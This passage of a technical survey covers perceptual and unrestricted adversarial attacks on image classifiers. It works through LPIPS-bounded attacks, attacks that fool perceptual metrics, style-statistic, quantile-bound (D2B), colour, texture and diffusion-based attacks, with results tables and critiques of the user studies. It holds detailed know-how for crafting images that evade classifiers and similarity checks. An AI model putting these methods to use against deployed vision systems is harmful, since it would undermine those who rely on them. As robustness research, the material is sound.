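Laidlaw and colleagues then used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to test how visible their attacks were. Participants saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each, in random order, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and answered "same" or "different". The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants also saw identical pairs, and called 4.1% of them different.

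The table gives the results for each attack at its medium budget. The JPEG attack alters the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses. The warp attack is the spatial attack by Xiao and colleagues, and the recolouring attack is ReColorAdv.

| Attack | Pairs called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2, about 3 levels per value | 12% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 16% | 25.2% |
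| Warp | 17% | 34.7% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD, 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA, 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

Each attack's success rate was measured on a classifier trained to resist that attack, so the rates are not all for the same classifier. Even so, the perceptual attacks succeed often for how visible their changes are. With its budget halved to 0.25, LPA still succeeded on 76.5% of images, and participants called 14% of the pairs different.

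AlexNet's distance correlated strongly with these answers (0.94). But the correlation is between the average distance for each attack and the average share of people who noticed it, so it is weak evidence about single images. PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, yet participants noticed LPA's changes three times as often. A distance can rank attacks in roughly the right order and still be badly wrong about a particular change to a particular photograph. This makes the study easier to reconcile with Sen and colleagues' finding that raw network distances matched individual visibility thresholds poorly.

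### Training on perceptual adversarial examples

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images altered within an LPIPS budget. To save time, it uses a fast version of LPA that runs a single round and skips the final projection, so some training images exceed the budget.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with training against attacks limited by pixel norms, using ResNet-50 networks and 100 of ImageNet's classes. The "all five" column gives the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every one of the five non-perceptual attacks. All figures are accuracies in percent.

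| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warp | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

PAT more than doubled the best combined accuracy without training on any of the five attacks. Its advantage over L2 training comes almost entirely from higher accuracy on warps and recolouring, which can produce large pixel norms. LPIPS gives similar distances to all five kinds of change, so one moderate limit covers them all, while a limit on a pixel norm would have to be very large.

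However, participants noticed the recolouring attack in 42% of pairs at the budget used, so the 32.5% does not measure robustness to invisible changes. PAT also does not make a classifier robust across the whole LPIPS budget. Under LPA, accuracy fell to 1.6% even for the model trained with AlexNet's distance, the same distance LPA used in the test.

On CIFAR-10, PAT's lead was smaller. The best model trained directly on the test attacks labelled 21.4% of images correctly under all of them and 84.0% with no attack. Self-bounded PAT reached 21.9% and 82.4%. The AlexNet version reached 27.8% under all the attacks, but its accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 71.6%. PAT took a quarter of the training time and did not require knowing the attacks in advance, which is probably its main advantage here.

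### Fooling the distance itself

Since LPIPS is computed by a neural network, an attacker can design a perturbation to change its output. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 examples from BAPPS on which all five human judges had chosen the same copy as closer to the original. They perturbed that copy until the metric rated the other one as closer.

The PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most 3.8 levels. Another attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores. The table shows how often each attack reversed a metric's judgement that had agreed with people's. DISTS is a learned metric that compares structure and texture. VGG is a larger network than AlexNet.

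| Metric | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

The PGD perturbations that succeeded against the AlexNet version of LPIPS had an average root-mean-square size of only 1.3 levels. Some learned metrics are much harder to attack than others. On a second dataset, of 256 by 256 pixel images, PGD reversed 73.3% of LPIPS judgements but only 3.7% of DISTS judgements.

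Ghildyal and Liu judge the perturbations imperceptible from their size and by inspecting them. This is plausible for PGD but doubtful for the single-pixel change. Their example has a root-mean-square change of 1.38 levels. If all of it falls on one pixel of a 64-by-64 image, that pixel changes by about 88 levels in each colour channel, enough to leave a visible dot on a plain background.

Perturbations made to fool one metric can also fool others. Ghildyal and Liu warped images to fool AlexNet's LPIPS and kept 2,726 whose changes they could not see. These reversed 6% of the correct judgements by DISTS and 4% of those by SSIM. After 20 further PGD steps against LPIPS, the shares rose to 33% and 26%. Adding a second metric to an attack's checks therefore helps less than it would if the metrics failed independently.

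In these experiments, a nearly invisible change makes LPIPS too high, so an LPIPS budget would wrongly exclude the image. An attacker who wants to pass off a visible change as imperceptible needs the opposite error, a low distance for an image that looks different. Ghildyal and Liu also ran their attack in this direction, making the worse copy score as more similar to the original. An LPIPS budget favors such errors even when an attack doesn't deliberately target them, because it allows larger changes in directions that LPIPS underrates. This may be why people noticed LPA's images so much more often than PPGD's.

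These errors matter less for defence than for claims that a perturbation is invisible. If an LPIPS budget admits some visible changes, training on them may reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it does not weaken the defence. The budget only has to include more of the changes that attackers might use than a pixel norm does, and the results against warps and recolouring suggest that it does. A low LPIPS does not prove that a perturbation is invisible, and it is even weaker evidence if the attack minimised LPIPS itself.

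### Distances that resist attack

Newer perceptual distances often start from larger networks. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and DINO learns from images without labels. Both turn an image into a single list of numbers, and the distance between two images is the angle between their lists. DreamSim combines the features of one DINO and two CLIP networks and adjusts them to fit human judgements of similarity in the NIGHTS dataset. The images in NIGHTS differ in pose, perspective, colour, shape and number of objects, rather than in noise and blur, as in BAPPS.

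Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared these distances with three kinds designed to resist attack:

- **R-LPIPS** is LPIPS with adversarial training on BAPPS.
- **LipSim** uses a network whose features never move further than the image does in L2. This makes it possible to prove that small enough perturbations cannot reverse a comparison.
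- **R-CLIP and R-DINO** are CLIP and DINO after adversarial training on ImageNet. In one version, the training keeps the features of a perturbed image close to those that the original network gave the clean image.

The table shows how often each distance led to the same choice of image as people made, without an attack and with an attack that changed the reference image by up to 4/255. R-CLIP and R-DINO are the versions just described, which were not fitted to human choices.

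| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| R-CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| R-DINO | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

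DreamSim agrees best with people on NIGHTS but has almost no resistance to attack. Here, adversarial training improved both agreement with people and robustness, although it usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. Croce and colleagues suggest that this training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. After fitting to NIGHTS, R-CLIP reached 95.3% without an attack and 85.6% with one.

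The BAPPS results matter more for judging perturbations because the distortions in BAPPS are closer to what an attack does to an image. On BAPPS, even the fitted R-CLIP kept only 30.2% of its judgements under attack, below the 50% that random guessing would score.

Robust distances could also be too loose as limits on an attack. R-CLIP's training teaches the network to ignore any change of up to 4/255, but participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed 11% of L∞ perturbations of that size. A budget measured with R-CLIP might therefore allow visible grain in a clear sky. Croce and colleagues tested their distances on comparing, retrieving and filtering images, tasks that would not reveal this problem.

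## Limiting changes to internal features by their statistics and distributions

LPIPS adds up the changes to all of a network's features, so a limit on LPIPS still allows a few features to change a lot if the others change little. An attack can instead limit each activation separately, or limit a statistic such as the average activation of a channel.

### A fixed share of each activation's range

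The obvious method is to apply the pixel-level L∞ budget to internal features. The attacker runs the network on its training images, records the smallest and largest value of every activation, and lets each activation change by up to a fixed share of its range. *D2B* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of an activation that ranges from 0 to 1,000 and has a value of 500 on the original image, so a 10% limit lets it vary between 400 and 600.

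This produced unnatural pictures even with a limit of 2%. Equal changes to pixels are not equally visible either, but pixels at least share a unit, which activations lack. A small change to some activations requires a large change to the image, while others can change many times as much with little effect.

Dividing by the range does not solve the problem, because the range depends on the two most extreme training images. If an activation followed a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), it would range from roughly −5 to 5 over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A 10% limit would then let it move by 1 in either direction. Moving from 0 to 1 would take it past 34% of the training images, while moving from 4 to 5 would take it past almost none. The same change can therefore make a typical value unusual or barely affect how unusual it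 is.

### Separating style from content

One response is to limit statistics of each channel, taken over all positions in the image. In style transfer, which can redraw a portrait in the manner of van Gogh, a common method treats the mean and spread of each channel as the picture's style. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, built an attack on this idea. For channel c of a feature grid B with H rows and W columns, the two statistics are

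$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} B_{hwc}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(B_{hwc} - \mu_c)^2}$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves a pattern of highs and lows, which represents the content. To combine the content of image p with the style of image q, the method rescales p's pattern with q's statistics:

$$B^{o}_c = \sigma^{q}_c \, \frac{B^{p}_c - \mu^{p}_c}{\sigma^{p}_c} + \mu^{q}_c$$

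The main version of the attack needs no second picture. It multiplies each channel's standard deviation and mean by two factors, and searches for factors that fool the classifier:

$$B'_{hwc} = e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}(B_{hwc} - \mu_c) + e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\mu_c, \qquad |\tau^{\sigma}_c|,\, |\tau^{\mu}_c| \le \epsilon$$

For untargeted attacks, ε is ln 1.5, so each factor lies between two thirds and one and a half. For targeted attacks, ε is ln 2, so each factor lies between one half and two.

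A channel with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 has a mean of 4. Raising the spread by 20% and the mean by 50% gives 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 and 9.6. The values keep their order and relative spacing, so the channel still responds most strongly in the same places.

On ImageNet, the attack works on a layer of VGG-19 with 512 channels and adjusts only 1,024 numbers, two per channel. Each number affects the whole image, which prevents isolated bright specks but also means the attack cannot leave a chosen region, such as the sky, unchanged.

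In a second version, the attacker supplies several pictures, and the attack looks for a weighted average of their statistics that fools the model.

### Turning the features back into a picture

The altered features still have to become an image. Xu and colleagues train a second network, the decoder, to draw one. They take pairs of training images from the same class, combine the content of one with the style of the other, and have the decoder produce a picture x_r. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

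$$L_{content} = \|f(x_r) - B^{o}\|_2$$

$$L_{style} = \sum_{i} \|\mu(\phi_i(x_q)) - \mu(\phi_i(x_r))\|_2 + \sum_{i} \|\sigma(\phi_i(x_q)) - \sigma(\phi_i(x_r))\|_2$$

Here f is the part of VGG-19 that computes the features, and φᵢ is one of its layers. The content loss is low if the generated image produces the intended features when passed back through the network. The style loss compares the generated image's channel statistics with those of the style image, using four layers for ImageNet.

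This training assumes that two pictures of the same class differ only in style. But two photographs of dogs also differ in pose and background, although averaging over positions discards much of that information.

The attack keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts the factors to lower the sum of the content loss and a loss that rewards misclassification. Sign steps like those in PGD made the content loss large, so the attack uses gradients capped in size instead.

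The decoder does not reproduce the original image exactly. In tests on a robust ImageNet model, decoding unaltered features changed the images by an L2 distance of 44.7, and the untargeted attack raised this only to 54.9. If the images measured 224 by 224 pixels, these distances correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 29 and 36 levels on a 0–255 scale. Most of the pixel change therefore came from decoding, which did not lower the classifier's accuracy.

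Redrawing also changes more than style. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the normalised patterns of the original and attacked images, which would be zero if only style had changed. It was 236, slightly more than the 227 for PGD, whose pixel changes were about a sixth as large. Redrawing without an attack gave a distance of 214.

Changing only the means of the features mostly affected the background and the overall colour tone, while changing only their standard deviations affected shapes and relative colours. Changing features in deeper layers of VGG-19 altered outlines and textures as well as colours.

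### How real the restyled pictures look

Participants saw an original image and its restyled version for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. The human preference rate is the share of pairs in which people chose the altered image, so 50% means they cannot tell the two apart. Ten people judged each of 50 pairs, and Xu and colleagues repeated the study at several attack strengths, with 110 participants in total.

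The average rate was 41.9%. If people guessed when they noticed nothing, they recognised the altered picture in about 16% of pairs. Xu and colleagues call the attack "largely imperceptible", but this average covers several strengths and does not show how visible the attack was at its strongest setting.

They also compared the style attack with others. The hue and saturation attack is the one by Hosseini and Poovendran.

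| Other attack | Preferred the style attack | Preferred the other | Success of the style attack | Success of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40% | 60% | 88% | 58% |
| Colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues | 67% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Hue and saturation | 79% | 20% | 100% | 64% |

The PGD comparison used a robust model, and the other two used an ordinary ResNet-50. The preference rates in each row add up to about 100%, which suggests that participants chose between the two attacks' pictures. If so, the 67% means that the style attack's pictures looked better than the colour attack's, but not that either looked real.

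*LocalStyleFool* (2024) reports that video attacks that transfer style to every pixel leave unnatural colours and textures in some places. Its own attack therefore restyles separate regions. In its user study, nearly 30% of participants judged both videos they saw to be real.

Pixel attacks also change feature statistics, even though they don't target style. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined CIFAR-10 images altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack and by 100-step PGD. Under both attacks, the feature means and standard deviations varied less from image to image than they did for clean images. A limit on these statistics would therefore restrict some pixel attacks too.

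### Recolouring with a colouring network

The colour attack in the table comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019). It does not limit the size of the change, and relies on a network trained to colour greyscale photographs plausibly.

The colouring network C receives the picture's lightness X_L, a few colour hints X_ab, and a mask M that marks where the hints apply. The attack leaves the network alone and changes the hints and the mask until the target classifier F answers with the wrong class t:

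$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M,\, X_{ab}} J_{adv}\left(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\right)$$

J_adv is the usual classification loss. The network has learned to keep colours smooth within an object, so the changes follow outlines instead of forming speckle.

Plausible colours also depend on the object. A road is nearly always grey, but an umbrella can be almost any colour. Bhattad and colleagues sort the picture's colours into eight clusters and measure how uncertain the colouring network is about each one. They take 50 hints from the original colours in the clusters where the network is most certain, which discourages the attack from changing those colours. Hints from more clusters made the pictures more realistic but the attack easier to defend against.

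Changing the colouring network itself produced much stranger colours. The whole picture turned greenish when the target was a golf cart, and a grey road turned blue when the target was a tench, a freshwater fish.

### Borrowing texture from another picture

The texture attack from the same paper uses statistics of pairs of channels. For each pair, it multiplies the two channels' activations at each position and adds up the products over the picture. These sums form a Gram matrix, which records which features occur together but not where.

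Within one layer, multiplying a channel by itself and averaging over positions gives μ² + σ², so the Gram matrix contains information about the statistics that the style attack changes. Bhattad and colleagues got more natural pictures by pairing channels from two neighbouring layers, m and n:

$$G^{m,n}_{ij}(I) = \sum_p f^{m}_{i,p}\,(U f^{n})_{j,p}$$

Here f denotes the features, p is a position, and U enlarges the smaller layer to match the other. The attack adjusts the pixels to bring the image's Gram matrices closer to those of a "texture source", while a classification loss with a very small weight pushes the image towards the target class.

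When the source was a random picture, its textures were clearly visible. The best source was the picture of the target class whose features were closest to the original's, since the attack then had less to change.

Nothing in the objective keeps the picture close to the original, so long runs can make the photograph look like a painting. To avoid this, Bhattad and colleagues stop after one or at most three rounds of 14 steps.

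### The user study of colour and texture

Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 online workers pairs of real and altered pictures, each pair for three seconds. They also ran BIM with larger budgets to see how ordinary noise looks when its largest change is closer to that of their own attack. The table converts their figures to levels out of 255.

| Attack | Largest change | Root-mean-square change | Human preference rate |
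|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, small budget | 13 | 8 | 49.7% |
| BIM, enlarged | 54 | 30 | 35.5% |
| BIM, enlarged further | 88 | 30 | 33.2% |
| Colour, hints from 2 clusters | 125 | 25 | 43.7% |
| Colour, hints from 8 clusters | 108 | 15 | 47.6% |
| Texture, mildest setting | 50 | 10 | 43.3% |
| Texture, strongest setting | 80 | 20 | 40.6% |

The mildest texture setting and the first enlarged BIM have almost the same largest change, but BIM's root-mean-square change is three times as large. In the fairest comparison, between BIM at 30 levels and the colour attack at 25, the colour attack still does better by eight percentage points.

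The study's design makes the rates harder to interpret. For each attack, the researchers used 200 altered pictures and their 200 originals, yet report 600 different pairs. At most 200 of these pairs can contain a picture and its own original, so the rest must have shown two different photographs. In those pairs, participants may have picked whichever subject looked more like a typical photograph. With the small BIM budget, they preferred the altered picture about 50% of the time on average, but the rate was 75% for mergansers, a kind of duck, and only 27% for photocopiers.

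The rates therefore suggest that the pictures arouse little suspicion, but they are weaker evidence that people cannot tell them from the originals. When Xu, Tao and Zhang paired each picture with its original, a 500-step version of the colour attack reached only 14%.

### Choosing where to limit the activations

*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, by Xu, Tao and Zhang, describes D2B (Deep Distribution Bounded Attack), which limits each activation separately, according to the values it takes on ordinary images. D2B measures the changes in a reference model and attacks a target model. The two can be the same network, but a separate reference model worked best.

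They first choose the point in the reference model at which to apply the limits, and call the set of activations at that point a "throttle plane". Across the training images, each activation in a suitable plane should follow a roughly normal distribution. All the information that flows from the image to the answer should also pass through the plane, because otherwise the attack can make changes that the limits do not cover.

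A ResNet shows why both conditions matter. Each block of this network splits its input into two branches. One branch applies convolutions, and the other, the shortcut, passes the input on. The block adds the results and applies a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. The researchers tried four positions in one block of a robust ResNet-152:

| Position of the limits | Distribution | Captures all the information | Pictures |
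|---|---|---|---|
| After the ReLU | many values at exactly zero | yes | unnatural |
| After the addition, before the ReLU | near normal | yes | best of the four |
| After the convolutions only | near normal | no | unnatural |
| On both branches, separately | differs by branch | yes | worse than after the addition |

ReLU maps all negative values to zero, so −0.1 and −5 give the same output. An attack can therefore change the image a great deal without changing the ReLU output, as long as the value stays negative. In a residual network, limiting only the convolution outputs leaves the shortcut connections unconstrained.

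Limiting each branch separately fails because the changes add up. Suppose the two branches' values are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. If both rise from 0 to 0.25, each passes the values of about 10% of ordinary images, but their sum rises from 0 to 0.5 and passes about 14%.

Xu, Tao and Zhang prefer normal distributions because, for a given mean and variance, they have the highest entropy and so carry the most information. This argument is incomplete, because the convolution branch had the highest entropy of the four positions and still gave unnatural pictures. A limit based on rank also works for any smooth distribution, not only a normal one. Avoiding the pile of zeros and covering every path probably matter more than the exact shape of the distribution.

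D2B uses three planes at once, so that the early ones can limit local texture and the deeper ones larger shapes.

### The quantile bound

Let y be the activation's value on the original image and C(y) the share of training images on which it is no higher than y. The quantile bound lets this share change by at most ε. The new value y′ must satisfy

$$C^{-1}\left(\max(C(y) - \epsilon,\, 0)\right) \;\le\; y' \;\le\; C^{-1}\left(\min(C(y) + \epsilon,\, 1)\right)$$

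C⁻¹ converts a share back into an activation value. The table below gives the limits for a standard normal activation and an ε of 10%. The last column gives the limits under the simpler rule, which allows a change of up to 10% of a range from −5 to 5.

| Original value | Share of images at or below it | Quantile bound | Fixed share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.25 to 0.25 | −1 to 1 |
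| 1 | 84% | 0.65 to 1.57 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.16 to the largest observed value | 1 to 3 |

The quantile bound is tight in the middle of the distribution, where many images have similar values, and looser towards the tails. An activation that starts at 2 cannot fall below 1.16, but it can rise to about 5. Only 2% of the training images have values above 2, so no increase can reach the 10% limit.

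Activations above the 90th percentile have no effective upper limit, and those below the 10th have no effective lower limit. On a typical picture, about a fifth of the activations are therefore unlimited on one side. Xu, Tao and Zhang argue that the model is probably insensitive to changes this far into the tail.

The open tails favour changes that strengthen features already prominent in the picture. If an activation responds to stripes, the attack can make a tabby cat's strong stripes much stronger, but can add only faint stripes to a picture where the activation is average. This fits the researchers' observation that the perturbation lies mostly on objects rather than the background. Viewers may still notice that the stripes have become too harsh, even if the network is insensitive to the change.

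The bounds in their experiments were usually looser than 10%. To set them, the researchers ran BIM with a pixel budget of about 10 levels and recorded the largest quantile change in each plane. On ResNet-50, these changes averaged 0.62, 0.83 and 0.90. The D2B40 setting limits changes to 40% of these averages, or about 0.35 in the third plane. At that bound, an activation in the middle of a normal distribution can move by a full standard deviation, and 70% of activations have no effective limit in one direction. D2B40 is still far stricter than BIM, which moved at least one activation through most of its distribution.

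### Keeping activations inside the bound

D2B changes pixels, so it can control activations only indirectly. Clipping works well for pixels but fails for activations. When an activation reaches its limit, clipping holds it there and sets its gradient to zero, so it no longer affects the next step. The pixels keep changing because of the other activations, and those changes can push the clipped activation's true value further past the limit. Clipping hides this during the attack, but the activation exceeds its limit when the finished picture goes through the unmodified network.

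Xu, Tao and Zhang therefore add a penalty, the polynomial barrier loss, for each activation:

$$L_i = k\left[\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y' - y)}{high - y} + \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y - y')}{y - low}\right]^{b}$$

*High* and *low* are the two limits from the quantile bound. Only one of the fractions can be above zero, so the bracket gives the share of the allowed distance that the activation has moved. With k = 100,000 and b = 200, the penalty is about 0.00007 at 90% of the distance, 3.5 at 95%, about 13,000 at 99% and 100,000 at the limit. An activation can therefore move almost freely until it comes close to the limit.

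The classic barrier in optimisation uses a logarithm, which is undefined beyond the limit. The calculation would break down here because a single step can switch on activations that a ReLU had held at zero and carry others past their limits. The polynomial still gives a finite penalty there, and its gradient leads back within the limit. However, an implementation needs a rule for cases where the original picture's activation already matches or exceeds the largest value seen in training, because *high* − *y* is then zero or negative.

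Xu, Tao and Zhang compared the barrier with clipping and with a two-step method, which first finds activations that fool the model and then searches for pixels that produce them. All three had the same tight limit of 1% of each activation's range in a robust ResNet-152. The third column shows the largest shift of any activation in each picture, as a share of the allowed distance, averaged over the pictures.

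| Method | Pictures within all limits | Worst activation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier | 97% | 91% | 25.8% |
| Two-step | 0% | 204% | 21.9% |
| Clipping | 0% | 429% | 21.9% |

The 0% figure may exaggerate the failure, since one violation among a great many activations is enough to put a picture outside the limits. But the worst activations also overshot by a factor of two or four. *D2B* gives a convincing reason for the two-step method's failure. Activations depend heavily on one another, so the first step tends to choose combinations that no picture can produce.

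### Smoothing out the checkerboard

With VGG16 as the reference model, some pictures had a checkerboard pattern. Xu, Tao and Zhang suspect that this happened because D2B limits each activation without regard to its neighbours. They measure each quantile change as a share of the bound,

$$\Delta = \frac{|C(y') - C(y)|}{\epsilon}$$

and penalise activations that change by more or less than the average of the surrounding 3-by-3 area:

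$$L_{smooth} = \frac{\alpha}{DHW}\sum_{d,h,w}\left(\mathrm{AvgPool}_{3\times3}(\Delta)_{dhw} - \Delta_{dhw}\right)^2$$

D is the number of channels, H and W are the height and width of the plane, and α is 10. The table shows the effect in attacks on the robust ResNet-152. D2B10 allows 10% of the quantile changes measured for BIM, and D2B50 allows 50%.

| Setting | Preference rate without smoothing | With smoothing | Success without | Success with |
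|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2B10 | 13% | 50% | 62% | 67% |
| D2B50 | 14% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Without smoothing, people recognised the weak attack's pictures as easily as the strong attack's, probably because they could see the checkerboard in both. Smoothing removed the checkerboard and brought recognition of D2B10 down to chance level. The six-point gain for D2B50 is less certain because, with three people judging each of 100 pairs, it is only about twice the standard error. The larger changes remained visible with or without smoothing.

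Because the formula uses absolute values, it also fails to penalise two neighbours that move equally far in opposite directions, even though such changes could form a checkerboard.

### Whether quantiles beat ranges

Clipping alone could have caused the first experiment to fail, so Xu, Tao and Zhang used the barrier loss to enforce both kinds of limit, with the same VGG16 planes and robust target. The quantile bound gave a higher SSIM at every strength. People also preferred its images, but only when the limits allowed more than 20% of BIM's quantile change. With tighter limits, they slightly preferred the images made with the fixed share of the range, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

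The reference model also affects the result. VGG16 gave more natural pictures, while the robust ResNet-152 allowed stronger attacks. The activations in VGG16's planes are closer to a normal distribution, which the researchers suggest as a possible reason.

D2B's changes are also distributed differently from BIM's. At nearly the same confidence against ResNet-50, D2B40 changed the image less overall, with an L2 norm of 7.9 compared with 10.8 for BIM, but it changed a few pixels much more. Its largest pixel change was about 28 levels, compared with 10 for BIM. In a human study, D2B did better than the other attacks at similar levels of success.

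### Activations that belong together

The quantile bound limits each activation separately, but an unusual combination of activations can also make a picture look wrong. Suppose two activations follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.99, as might happen if they respond to the two sides of the same thin line. If both start at 0, an ε of 10% allows one to rise to 0.25 while the other falls to −0.25.

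Each value remains ordinary on its own, but the gap between them is unusually large. With that correlation, the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a gap of 0.5 is more than three and a half standard deviations. Only about one in 3,000 ordinary pictures would have a gap that large. Smoothing does not help with this pair because the two changes are equally large.

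A bound on joint distributions would catch unusual combinations of activations, but these distributions are much harder to estimate. A plane with 100,000 activations has about five billion pairs, and larger groups can also be unusual.

### Whether a network notices what people notice

The style attack and D2B both assume that a change that is small in a network's features also looks small to a person. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) tests this assumption directly. For each network layer, it uses the matrix JᵀJ, which also appears in the perceptual attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, to predict how strongly the layer responds to any small change in the picture. The eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the changes that the layer responds to most and least, respectively. If the layer resembles human vision, people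 should notice the first at a very low strength and the second only at a high one.

Ten observers saw an original and a distorted photograph for one second each and said which looked more distorted. The threshold was the distortion strength at which they chose correctly 75% of the time. The test used six photographs and six layers of VGG16.

The early layers predicted human thresholds better than the deeper ones. Changes that barely affected a layer's features were generally easier for people to see when the layer was deeper. A limit on deep features can therefore allow visible changes, as an LPIPS budget can.

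D2B's three VGG16 planes lie in the first, second and third convolutional blocks. The first two are close to layers that did well in this test, while the third is close to one that did worse. Using all three offers some protection, since a visible change that stays within the third plane's limits may still exceed those of the first. The style attack takes its features from the fourth block and has no such limits on earlier blocks, although its decoder restricts which images it can produce.

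Networks can also ignore some changes completely. Model metamers are different images or sounds that produce the same response at some layer of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used them in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* to show that networks and biological perception ignore different changes. If two pictures produce identical activations in every throttle plane, the quantile change between them is zero, so the second picture would satisfy even the strictest bound, however different it looked.

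Training a network on human quality ratings does not remove the mismatch. Berardino and colleagues fitted several models to the same database of rated distortions, including a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, a reweighted VGG16, and a model of early vision with only 12 parameters. All three predicted new ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. But in a test of the most and least noticeable changes with 19 observers, the early-vision model was far better than the other two. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) notes that this test covers only the extremes, so it cannot distinguish models that agree there but differ in between.

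The small model adjusts its responses to the local brightness and contrast, which accounts for some masking. Because its outputs are differentiable, an attack could in principle place quantile bounds on them as well as on the features of VGG16. The attack would still need a separate limit on colour, since the model works on luminance.

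## Building the image with a generative model

The style attack needs a decoder to turn its altered features back into an image. Other attacks use a generative model for this step, a network trained on a large collection of images to produce new ones. The model maps a compact list of numbers, the latent code, to an image. Because it is trained to produce natural-looking images, changing the code should produce plausible content, such as a different fold in a curtain, rather than grain.

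### From a code to a photograph

Early attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a random code into a picture, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song and colleagues generated adversarial examples without an original photograph. Collins, French and colleagues object in *NatADiff* (2025) that steering a GAN towards a misclassification often makes its pictures worse.

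Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the picture x₀ receives more and more random noise ε:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \beta_t \epsilon$$

As the step t increases, α shrinks and β takes over, until only noise is left. The network sees x_t and predicts ε, which gives an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \beta_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\alpha_t}$$

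Dividing by a small α magnifies any error in the prediction, so a single estimate from heavy noise is poor. The model therefore generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time, usually guided by a caption.

Stable Diffusion, an open model that several of these attacks use, works on a compressed version of the picture. Its encoder turns a 256-by-256 colour image into a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position, which is 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. A decoder turns the grid back into an image. The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder (VAE).

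This compression loses detail. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, passed unattacked photographs through the encoder and decoder and measured a PSNR of 26.0 dB, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 13 levels. A pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 can't change an image that much, since its PSNR never falls below 30 dB. Attacks that use this autoencoder would therefore exceed the usual pixel limits on most pictures even without an adversarial change.

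### DiffAttack: editing a partly noised photograph

DiffAttack, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, edits an existing photograph in three stages:

1. It runs the denoising process backwards for a few steps, which gives a partly noised latent. Without an attack, the model could rebuild the photograph closely from this latent.
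2. It adjusts the latent to mislead a substitute classifier.
3. It removes the noise again and decodes the result.

The second stage minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$-a\,J(x', y) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{C}) + c\,\|S - S_{fix}\|_2^2$$

J is the substitute's classification loss, so the first term favors images that the substitute misclassifies. The other two terms use attention maps from the diffusion model. A cross-attention map records how strongly each part of the picture is linked to a word in the caption, here the name of the true class. C̄ is the average of these maps over the denoising steps, and its variance measures how unevenly the attention is spread. If four regions have values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.0675, and if all four have 0.25, it is zero. When the attention is spread evenly, the diffusion model no longer picks out the object. Chen and colleagues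 expect that a change that misleads the diffusion model as well as the substitute will fool more classifiers.

The third term preserves the layout. A self-attention map S records how each part of the picture relates to the others, and S_fix is the same map for an unaltered copy. These maps capture structure but little of the appearance, so the term does little to preserve colours and textures.

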